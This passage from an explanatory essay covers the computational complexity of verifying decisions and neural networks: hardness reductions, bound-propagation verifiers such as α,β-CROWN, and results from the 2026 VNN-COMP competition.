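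*Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012) studies route planning when roads are closed at random with known probabilities. A complete plan can be exponentially long because it needs instructions for every combination of closures the driver might discover. The paper proves that finding even the best first move is PSPACE-hard. An auditor checking only whether the driver was right to turn left at the first junction may therefore face a problem this hard.

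A weaker guarantee is much easier to prove. *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023) describes Westphal's result that, with at most k closures, a simple strategy keeps the driver's total distance within 2k + 1 times the length of the shortest open route. One such strategy is to try the shortest route that might still be open, return to the start on meeting a closure, and try again. No attempt is longer than the shortest open route, so each of up to k failed attempts adds at most twice that length, there and back, and the successful one adds at most that length once. This argument covers every possible set of closures, but the guarantee is loose, since with three closures the driver might travel seven times the necessary distance. Westphal also proved that no strategy can guarantee a smaller factor unless it makes some choices at random.

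A problem's level affects which tools work on it. Companies often solve NP-complete problems with integer programming, writing each problem as linear constraints on whole-number variables and running a general solver on it. Grüne and Wulf point out that problems complete for the second level have no integer program of polynomial size unless the second level equals NP. They mention a challenge from social choice theory, posed in 2016, that was still open when they wrote despite its very small input.

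Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy differ. If NP equalled coNP, a certificate could replace the final "for all" in any such claim. "For all routes" would become "there is a certificate", which would merge with the "there is" before it. Repeating this step would reduce the whole hierarchy to NP. Most complexity theorists doubt that this happens.

### One output, one decision or the whole system

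When a company says it has verified an AI system's decision, it may mean any of three things. It may have checked one output, for example that today's route visits every stop. It may have compared the decision with its alternatives and established that no shorter route was available today. Or it may have proved that the planner never leaves out a stop, whatever addresses it receives.

To claim that a decision was the best, the company has to rule out every alternative. It doesn't need a search to check one output against a clear rule, or to compare the decision with one named alternative, such as the driver's usual route. A claim about the system has to cover every input, even if the property is trivial to check on each one. The planner could produce ten thousand complete routes and still drop a stop on another list of addresses. A proof that it never drops a stop wouldn't show that its routes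 are short.

A claim about the whole system can belong to the same level as a claim about one decision. "The planner always returns the shortest route" covers every list of addresses and every route through them, but two "for all"s in a row count as one. A single list with a route shorter than the planner's refutes the claim. "Every list of 20 addresses in the district has a route under 500 km" belongs to the second level, because "for all lists" is followed by "there is a route".

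*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay based on a conference talk, defines verification as a question about the whole system, namely whether a given program has a given property. The essay also sketches a proof that, in general, hard work on some inputs can't make the rest easy. For arbitrary programs, deciding whether a program halts within n steps on each of K inputs takes about K times as long as deciding it for one. This limits methods that have to work on every program. A particular program may be simple enough for one analysis to cover all its inputs, as with the loan scorecard that only adds and subtracts fixed amounts.

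### Is checking easier than doing?

People who work on AI safety often say that verification is easier than generation. If so, people could supervise AI systems on work they couldn't do themselves. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a forum post, traces this intuition to the P versus NP problem and to examples such as passwords, which are easier to check than to guess. The post objects that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, checking is easier than finding for the hard problems in NP, but this doesn't show that it is easier for other problems.

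Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way to check that a large number is the product of exactly two primes, unless whoever chose the primes provides them. Similarly, a customer can refuse any program that doesn't come with a proof that it halts. Checking is then easier than doing, because the job now includes producing the proof.

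The manager can always check whether the system's route is the shortest by solving the problem again. With the Held–Karp algorithm, confirming the route takes as long as finding a shortest one. Checking may take far longer than the system took, because the system may have found the shortest route with a quick rule of thumb that provides no proof.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI systems, acknowledges that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet in a moment, but finding out whether it works takes years. The essay also notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or test cases, can make checking easier.

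A layperson can see that photos load on a website like Instagram. But trying out the site can't establish that no user can ever read another user's private messages, because that claim covers all possible inputs. Test cases have the same limitation, since they confirm only that the program works on those cases. This qualifies the essay's claim that, although such a site takes a team of engineers years to build, any layperson can quickly verify that it works.

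In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the principle with the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would struggle to find all the subtle bugs, but if a second model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. A real bug is a counterexample to the claim that the code is correct, and counterexamples are often quick to check. Programmers can fix each bug they confirm, but the code is harmless only if no harmful bug remains. If the second model reports nothing, the code may be safe, or both models may have missed something.

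## Why is it hard to prove that a neural network never gives a forbidden output?

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a neural network, a function that turns a list of numbers into an output by passing them through layers of simple units. The auditor still wants to prove that the interest rate never exceeds the legal maximum. Computer scientists call this a verification problem. Given a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, the task is to determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. For the bank, the allowed inputs are all the applications it accepts, and the forbidden outputs are the rates above the maximum.

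Many other claims fit the same format. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers describing the situation and produces five scores, and the lowest score determines the advice (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An engineer might want to prove that "turn left" never gets the lowest score when another aircraft is close on the left. The most widely studied property is local robustness, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). For an image classifier, the allowed inputs are then all images that differ only slightly from a given one, and the forbidden outputs are those that assign a different label.

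Mathematically, an input such as income can take any value on a continuous scale, so there are infinitely many possible applications and testing them one by one would never end. The structure of ReLU networks makes it possible to check a finite list of cases instead.

### Networks made of straight pieces

A ReLU unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it computes max(0, w·x + b). The unit is active on inputs where the total is positive.

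Take a network with one input, the size x of a loan in units of €10,000, where x runs from 0 to 10. The network has two ReLU units and computes this interest rate, in per cent:

rate = 6 + max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 5)

Up to x = 2 neither unit is active and the rate stays at 6. Between 2 and 5 only the first is active, and the rate rises in a straight line to 9. Above 5 both are active, and the rate falls in a straight line to 4. A straight line reaches its highest value at one of its ends, so the auditor only has to calculate the rate at 0, 2, 5 and 10. The highest of the four is 9, which proves that no loan size leads to a rate above 9%.

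In a network with two inputs, each first-layer unit switches between off and on at a straight line in the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Within a region, the same units are active, so the output is a linear function of the inputs. With d inputs, the boundaries are flat surfaces in d dimensions, and for any fixed d the number of regions can grow as fast as n^d. With five inputs, a single layer of 100 units can create about 79 million regions.

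Further layers cut the regions again. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and every additional copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies have 1,024 pieces but only 20 units, while a one-input network with all 20 units in a single layer has at most 21 pieces.

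*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) sets out an exact verification method that uses regions.

1. Start with the whole input space as one region.
2. Cut it along the boundaries where units in the first layer switch on. In each piece, the outputs of that layer are linear functions of the inputs.
3. The boundaries of the next layer are therefore flat within each piece. Cut along them, discard the empty pieces, and continue to the last layer.
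4. In each final region, check whether any allowed input gives a forbidden output.

When linear inequalities define the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, step 4 is a linear program, which means finding the largest value of a linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve linear programs, so each region is quick to check, and the proof is hard because of the number of regions.

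If a network has d inputs, ℓ layers counting the output layer, and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions is at most about n^((ℓ−1)d). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units in six layers of 50. A layer of that size can cut a five-dimensional region into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10^38 regions, though an actual network may have far fewer. Ladner and colleagues report that verifying the original ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and some runs did not finish.

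A claim of safety is false if even one region contains an input that gives a forbidden output. Someone who has found such an input can list which units it activates, using one bit per unit, and a checker can solve one linear program to confirm that some input with that pattern gives a forbidden output. The list also avoids the need to write down the input itself, whose real numbers might have too many digits. The question "Does some input give a forbidden output?" is therefore in NP.

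### Turning a logical formula into a network

A reduction from SAT shows that verification is hard in the worst case. Ladner and colleagues describe SAT ReLU, a set of test problems that each encode a formula with v variables and c clauses as a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units and two outputs. The following weights produce a network of that size.

The example formula has two variables and three clauses, and it is true only when x and y are both true:

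(x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y)

1. Give the network one input per variable. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but the network also accepts everything in between.
2. Add one hidden unit per clause, which computes 1 minus the total value of the clause's parts, or zero if that is negative. The value of "not x" is 1 − x. The three units are max(0, 1 − x − y), max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). When the inputs are 0s and 1s, a clause unit outputs 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true.
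3. Make the first output, the score, equal to 1 minus the sum of the clause units. For inputs of 0 and 1, the score reaches 1 exactly when every clause is true.
4. Add two hidden units per variable, max(0, x) and max(0, 2x − 1) in the case of x. The first minus the second is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output, the penalty, is the sum of these differences over all the variables.
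5. Forbid every output with a score of at least 1 and a penalty of at most 0.

| x | y | Clause units | Score | Penalty | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | **yes** |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The network can produce a forbidden output because the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, (not x or not y), with the unit max(0, x + y − 1), makes the formula unsatisfiable and lowers the score at x = y = 1 to 0. At x = y = 1/2 the score is still 1, and only the penalty prevents this input from counting as a solution. Without the penalty, setting every input to 1/2 would appear to satisfy any formula whose clauses have at least two parts.

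Allowing a small tolerance does not make the problem easier. If the auditor accepts a penalty of up to 0.1, every input must lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. If rounding the inputs gives an assignment that makes some clause false, the parts of that clause add up to at most 0.1. Its unit therefore outputs at least 0.9, and the score is at most 0.1, far below 1.

Writing down the network takes little longer than writing down the formula, so a fast method for proving that networks never give forbidden outputs could also quickly prove when a formula has no solution. The SAT ReLU set contains 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, so its largest networks have at most 700 hidden units. The set is meant to expose bugs in verification programs, since the right answers are known in advance.

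In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published a reduction from 3-SAT in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early program for verifying ReLU networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit that paper with proving the problem NP-complete. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Why having few inputs does not help enough

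The SAT construction needs one input for every variable, so a hard formula leads to a network with many inputs, but ACAS Xu has only five. Researchers also commonly assume that complicated data, such as photographs, lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. One might therefore hope that verification is manageable when d, the number of inputs, is small.

For a fixed number of inputs, d, and a fixed number of layers, checking every region takes polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. For a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of n = 1,000 units, n^d is 10^30. An algorithm that took 2^d·n^2 steps would need only about 10^9. Both formulas are exponential in d, but the second keeps d out of the exponent of n, so a large network with few inputs would be quick to verify. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm of the second type,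 whose running time is a function of the parameter, here d, multiplied by a fixed polynomial.

Froese and colleagues presented their answer at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and extended it that September. They proved that verification has no such algorithm unless a widely held conjecture is false, even for networks with one hidden layer. The proof is a reduction from a graph problem that is like choosing a committee. A company has k departments, and only some pairs of employees can work together. The problem is to decide whether there is a committee with one member from each department in which every pair can work together.

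The reduction builds a network with one input per department, however many people work there. With three departments of two people each, it could give the employees the numbers 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. An input of (2, 4, 21) then proposes a committee. The hidden units form narrow spikes, each made from three ReLU units:

- For each department, the network has a spike of height 1 at the number of every employee. The spike falls to zero at a distance of 1/8.
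- For each pair of departments, the network adds the two inputs and has a spike of height 1 at the sum for every pair of employees who get along. This spike falls to zero at a distance of 1/4.

The numbers come from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. If the employees were numbered 1 to 6, employees 1 and 4 would have the same sum as employees 2 and 3, so the network could not distinguish the two pairs. The widths of the spikes also prevent inputs between whole numbers from being counted as a compatible pair that does not exist, because if each of two inputs is within 1/8 of an employee's number, their sum is within 1/4 of the right total.

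The output is the sum of the spikes. With three departments, there are three department spikes and three pair spikes, so the output can reach 6 if a suitable committee exists and otherwise never exceeds 5. Anyone who could quickly verify that the output never exceeds 5 could quickly solve the committee problem.

Froese and colleagues turn this into a statement about running time by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Under this hypothesis, the number of steps needed to find a committee has an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Because the network has k inputs, the exponent for verification must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The exponent for checking every region grows at the same rate, and in this sense they call that simple method essentially optimal.

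"Essentially" is needed because the result doesn't fix the constant in the exponent. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could take about n^(cd) steps for some c below 1. With ten inputs and 1,000 units, halving the exponent would reduce 10^30 steps to 10^15, which a computer doing a billion steps a second could finish in about 12 days.

The running-time result also depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which may be false. If the refutations that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 survive review, the argument that no method can do much better than checking every region will lose its basis. Verification would still be NP-hard, and W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1]-hardness is the counterpart of NP-hardness in the theory of fixed-parameter tractability, and most theorists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. That belief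 follows from the exponential time hypothesis but could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

Depth makes verification hard, as input dimension does. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. One number can encode a list of choices in its digits, so the first layers extract the digits and the remaining layers check the choices. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows only in proportion to ℓ + d, where ℓ is the number of layers and d is the number of inputs. The exponent for checking every region is (ℓ − 1)d, so each input adds more to the exponent when the network has more layers.

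### A rough answer can be just as hard

An auditor might settle for an estimate of the highest output. Froese and colleagues show that for ReLU networks, approximating the maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Subtracting 5 from the output in the committee example makes the maximum 1 if a committee exists and at most 0 if none does. Even an estimate that could be off by a factor of 100 would show whether the maximum is positive, and therefore whether a committee exists.

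This seems to depend on a trick, because subtracting 5 moves the zero point. Before the subtraction the two cases differ only as 6 does from 5, and a rough estimate could not tell them apart. But one more hidden layer can make the gap as wide as one likes. Suppose the bank's network computes

rate = 5 + 20·max(0, output − 5)

where "output" is the total of the spikes. If no committee exists, every applicant pays 5%. If one exists, some applicant pays 25%. Estimating the highest rate to within nine percentage points would therefore settle whether there is a committee.

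Another way to avoid searching would be to limit how sharply the output can change. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If an auditor knew that this constant was small, they could learn a lot about the outputs for nearby inputs by testing a few points. But calculating it exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and Froese and colleagues report that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two.

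### How narrow can a hard network be?

The deep single-input networks in these proofs still have many units in each layer. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026), Bournez, Cohen and colleagues asked how small a network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer, can be before verification becomes easy. Their networks take one number between 0 and 1 as input and can have any number of layers.

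A network of width 1 is easy to check because each layer can only stretch, shift, reverse or flatten a single number. As the input increases, the output either never falls or never rises, so the auditor can find the highest and lowest outputs by running the network on 0 and 1.

Bournez and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete at width 4. Their reduction encodes an assignment for a SAT formula in the base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "p true, q false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. In base 4, numbers that start with 1 lie below 1/2 and numbers that start with 3 are at least 3/4, so the output of a ReLU network, which cannot jump, can climb gradually in the gap between them. Binary digits would not work, because the first binary digit changes abruptly at 1/2.

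The network then checks the clauses one at a time. It carries two numbers from layer to layer, the code and a flag that records failures. For each clause it raises the flag by 3/4, extracts the digits of the code one at a time, and lowers the flag again if a digit makes the clause true. It moves each digit to the end of the code after use, so the original code is back in place for the next clause. For the formula (p or not q) and (not p or q), the code 7/16 satisfies the first clause but fails the second, so the final output is 3/4. The code 5/16, which means both variables are true, gives 0.

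This takes three units per layer, two for the code and the flag and one for the calculations. But it only works if the input is a valid code, because other numbers between 0 and 1 might give an output of 0 by accident. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a small subnetwork that, after n repetitions, outputs 0 only when the input is close to one of the 2^n valid codes. It does the same job as the penalty units in the SAT ReLU networks. Carrying its result to the end takes a fourth unit in each layer. It is still an open question whether the problem is hard at widths 2 and 3 when the input can be any number between 0 and 1, or at width 2 when only valid codes are allowed.

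The proof assumes exact arithmetic. With 100 variables, two valid codes can differ by as little as about 10^-60, which is too small a difference for standard 64-bit numbers to represent at the codes' scale, so ordinary hardware could not run the network correctly. The SAT ReLU networks avoid this problem because their weights are small whole numbers. Bournez and colleagues do not offer their result as guidance for verifying large models, but it shows that capping the width at four, or at any larger number, is not enough to make verification tractable.

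### Networks that remain easy to check

Some questions are easy to answer for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the bank updates its model and wants to confirm that the new version gives the same rate as the old one on every input. The difference between the two models is also a network with one hidden layer, so the bank needs to check whether that network outputs zero everywhere. Each unit bends the output along one flat boundary, and units with other boundaries cannot cancel that bend. The bank can therefore group the units that share a boundary, check that the bends in each group cancel out, and check that what remains is zero. This takes polynomial time, but Froese and colleagues show that the problem becomes hard with a second hidden layer.

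Input-convex networks have no negative weights after the first layer, so their output is a convex function, one that never curves downwards. The lowest output can be found by solving a single linear program, so the bank could quickly prove that its rate never falls below some floor. Proving that the rate never exceeds some ceiling can be harder. For any graph, a network can have one input between 0 and 1 for each point and add up |x − y| over all pairs of linked points, where x and y are the inputs for the two points. Its output is highest at some setting where every input is 0 or 1, and there it equals the number of links between points set to 0 and points set to 1. Finding the highest possible number is the maximum cut problem, whose yes-or-no version is one of Karp's NP-complete problems.

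How hard it is to compute the Lipschitz constant of an input-convex network depends on how one measures distance. Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for when distance is the sum of the changes in the individual inputs. When distance is the largest single change, their method takes about 2^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs, so it is practical when d is small. For ordinary straight-line distance, they cite several independent proofs from 2026 that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

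Two-level lattice networks are a more useful case for an auditor who wants to prove that an output never exceeds a legal maximum. Such a network computes linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The output exceeds the legal maximum only if all the functions in some group exceed it on the same input, so the auditor can check this by solving one linear program per group. Ladner and colleagues include these networks among the competition's test problems to compare the specialised methods with general verification programs.

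All these cases restrict the network's design. Simple weights aren't enough, because each hidden unit in the committee construction has only a few non-zero weights, none of them very large. Froese and colleagues doubt that any obvious condition would keep the number of regions small, and they note that nobody knows whether networks trained on real data would meet one. They suggest choosing an architecture or training method that makes the finished network easier to verify.

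## How large a network can be verified in practice?

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units and therefore 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, conceivable on-off patterns. At the 2026 neural network verification competition, three programs each settled all 186 instances about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. The winner took about two seconds on many of them.

These programs all calculate a range that is certain to contain the network's output, rather than listing the patterns. They split the problem into cases only where that range is too wide to be conclusive.

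### Calculating a guaranteed range

Take the small network from the last section, which sets an interest rate from the size x of a loan, where x runs from 0 to 10:

rate = 6 + max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 5)

Its highest value is 9, which the auditor found by checking the ends of every straight piece. Larger networks have too many pieces for that. Bound propagation starts from the range of allowed inputs and calculates a range for each unit in turn. Since x lies between 0 and 10, x − 2 lies between −2 and 8, so the first unit outputs something between 0 and 8. The second outputs something between 0 and 5. Taking the largest first output and the smallest second output shows that the rate is at most 6 + 8 − 0 = 14. If the legal maximum is 15%, these few sums prove that every possible loan complies.

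Interval bound propagation is the version that needs the least computation. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the highest possible value of its input and each negative weight by the lowest.

A bound of 14 can't prove that the output stays within a legal maximum of 10%. The bound is too high because the method treats the two units as independent. The first unit outputs 8 only when x is 10, and then the second outputs 5, not 0. Errors of this kind build up from layer to layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing a tighter method with interval bounds in parts of networks with 256 units per layer. The final bounds moved by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. They were still valid, but far too loose to prove anything useful.

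The tighter method, CROWN, keeps track of how each unit depends on the original input. It encloses each undecided unit between two straight lines. If a unit's total z can be anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

λ·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. For the first unit, z is x − 2, so its output is at most 0.8x. The second unit's output is at least λ(x − 5). Putting both into the formula for the rate gives

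rate ≤ 6 + 0.8x − 2λ(x − 5)

With λ = 0, this is again at most 14. With λ = 0.4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 10 for every loan, which proves that the rate never exceeds 10%. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, using the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. It can choose a separate slope for each undecided unit.

### Splitting only the undecided units

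Now suppose the legal maximum is 9.5%. No value of λ brings the bound below 10, so α-CROWN cannot decide, even though the true maximum is 9. Branch and bound picks an undecided unit and looks separately at the inputs that switch it off and those that switch it on. Here it could pick the second unit:

- If the unit is off, x is at most 5 and the unit contributes nothing. The first unit's total now lies between −2 and 3, so its output is at most 0.6x. The rate is at most 6 + 0.6x, which is at most 9.
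- If the unit is on, x is at least 5. The first unit must then be on as well, and the rate is exactly 14 − x, which is at most 9.

Both bounds are below 9.5, so the proof is complete. Two units have four on-off patterns, but the program had to check only two cases. In the first, the bound held without fixing whether the other unit was on, and in the second, the split had already determined the other unit's state.

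If the legal maximum were 8%, the bound of 9 in the first case would suggest trying x = 5. The network gives a rate of 9% for that input, which is a counterexample. When the suggested input gives a legal rate, the program splits the case again.

In a network with 300 units, a case that is settled after 20 splits covers up to 2^280 patterns. But the bounds may stay too loose to settle a case until almost every unit is fixed. The number of cases then grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

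The program α,β-CROWN, from a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois, combines these techniques. Earlier methods solved a linear program for each case. The β part instead builds the splits into the calculation of the bounds, so a graphics processor can work on thousands of cases at a time. α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2026. Its developers keep looking for ways to reduce the number of cases. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a new technique cut the running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

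CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete, which means they never verify a false property but may end without an answer. Branch and bound makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, so it always reaches an answer if it has enough time. In practice, a complete verifier often runs out of time first.

SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program, gives some idea of how much splitting adds. It looks for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. In 2026 it settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, though it also ran without a graphics processor. It settled 149 of 150 malware-detection instances, so some problems need almost no splitting.

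### The 2026 competition

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every program on rented machines of equal cost. Most entrants in 2026 chose one with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The time limits for a set of problems should add up to no more than six hours, so each ACAS Xu instance gets 116 seconds.

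Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances (94%) in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It settled all 1,080 instances from a single set of very small text classifiers, and 91% of the rest. The instances were not a random sample of networks that people want to verify. The entrants voted on which problems to include and could tune their programs, but the people who proposed the problems had often removed the easy ones.

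The program settles an instance either by proving that the network follows the rule or by finding a counterexample, a situation in which the network breaks it. For ACAS Xu, the 186 answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that each property covers | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
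| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | All states within set limits (2–6 numbers) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of flight situations (5 numbers) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence (30 numbers) | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes to one image (3,072 numbers) | 123 | 0 | 77 |
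| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to one image (3,072 numbers) | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to one image (2,700–12,288 numbers) | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image (150,528 numbers) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The properties that cover a wide range of inputs are all for small networks with few inputs. On the large networks, each proof covers only the immediate surroundings of a single image. For VGG-16, some properties allow only one pixel to change and others allow all of them to change, but each still covers only images close to the original. Another set tests whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after moving, and the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances in that set.

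This helps explain how a program can verify a network with 138 million parameters and fail on one with 76,000. If the inputs barely vary, most units stay on or stay off, and only the undecided ones need splitting. The ReluSplitter test set shows this effect with existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function but with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. The comparison with VGG-16 is not quite fair, because its 18 instances had about 20 minutes each, while the vision transformers had 100 seconds, and the transformer set left out images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify.

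### When a verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. They also counted an answer as incorrect if it reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Agate had 955 such incorrect answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on SoundnessBench, a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

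The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but the people who proposed this set warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. They had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples.

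Some "proofs" in the results don't come from a sound method. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". They still earned points, including for 115 ACAS Xu properties.

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code from their instructions. Bak is also one of the organisers who wrote the competition report. In the regular track, Vibecheck produced 1,947 proofs and 1,161 counterexamples, finishing just behind α,β-CROWN and well ahead of several programs that had been in development for years.

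The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck. It also settled all 100 SAT ReLU instances, whose correct answers are known in advance. These results are good evidence that the program works, but a bug that the test problems didn't trigger could still produce a false proof. The same is true of handwritten verifiers. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

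### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for each example and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The network therefore learns to give outputs that are correct and easy to bound.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. Each check tested whether small changes to the image could change its label, and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer. On a single machine, these alone would take almost 35 days.

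Verification timed out most often on a wide network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It timed out on 14.33% of the images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower version of the same network.

The narrower network is easier to verify, but those gaps are too large to tell whether it is also more robust. The verifier proved that the wide network labels 60.28% of the images correctly under every allowed change, compared with 66.04% for the narrower one. If every image that timed out is safe, the true figures are 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrower one.

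Making a network robust to larger changes reduces its accuracy. The verifier timed out on fewer than 1.5% of the images for the two CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, but these networks labelled under 58% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier could guarantee the label for only about 35% of images.

Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and no other program settled more than 33.

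### Why the worst case is often avoidable

Known SAT solvers also take exponential time in the worst case, but engineers routinely use them to check circuit designs with formulas of hundreds of thousands of variables.

Much of this success comes from learning from dead ends. Suppose a formula with 100 variables contains these two clauses:

(not x or not y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

If the solver sets x and y to true, the first clause forces z to be true and the second forces it to be false. The solver infers that x and y cannot both be true and adds the clause (not x or not y) to the formula. This rules out a quarter of all assignments, or 2^98 of them. A real solver goes through long chains of such forced values and adds thousands of clauses.

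NeuralSAT applies this idea to networks. When it finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it. Four programs, including NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, settled all 100 SAT ReLU instances in the competition.

Learning does not help with every formula. One well-known family encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole among n holes. This is obviously false, but in 1985 Armin Haken proved that refutations built from the basic reasoning steps these solvers use must grow exponentially with n. The formulas that engineers produce usually have more helpful structure, such as parts that hardly interact, but theorists cannot yet fully explain why they are so easy to solve.

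When a property of a network is false, a verifier can often find that out without an exhaustive search. It starts from an allowed input and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the output closer to the forbidden set. SuperSimple, which uses this method, found 1,007 counterexamples in the regular track, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Part of this gap exists because easy proofs were removed from some test sets, and part because a proof has to account for every input.

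### What rounding does to a proof

Most verifiers reason about networks as if computers used exact real numbers. Real hardware rounds after almost every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

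These differences are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. A larger input never gives a smaller output in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic, where an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. If a bank used this function to score applicants, a proof in exact arithmetic that more income never lowers the score would not hold for the program the bank runs.

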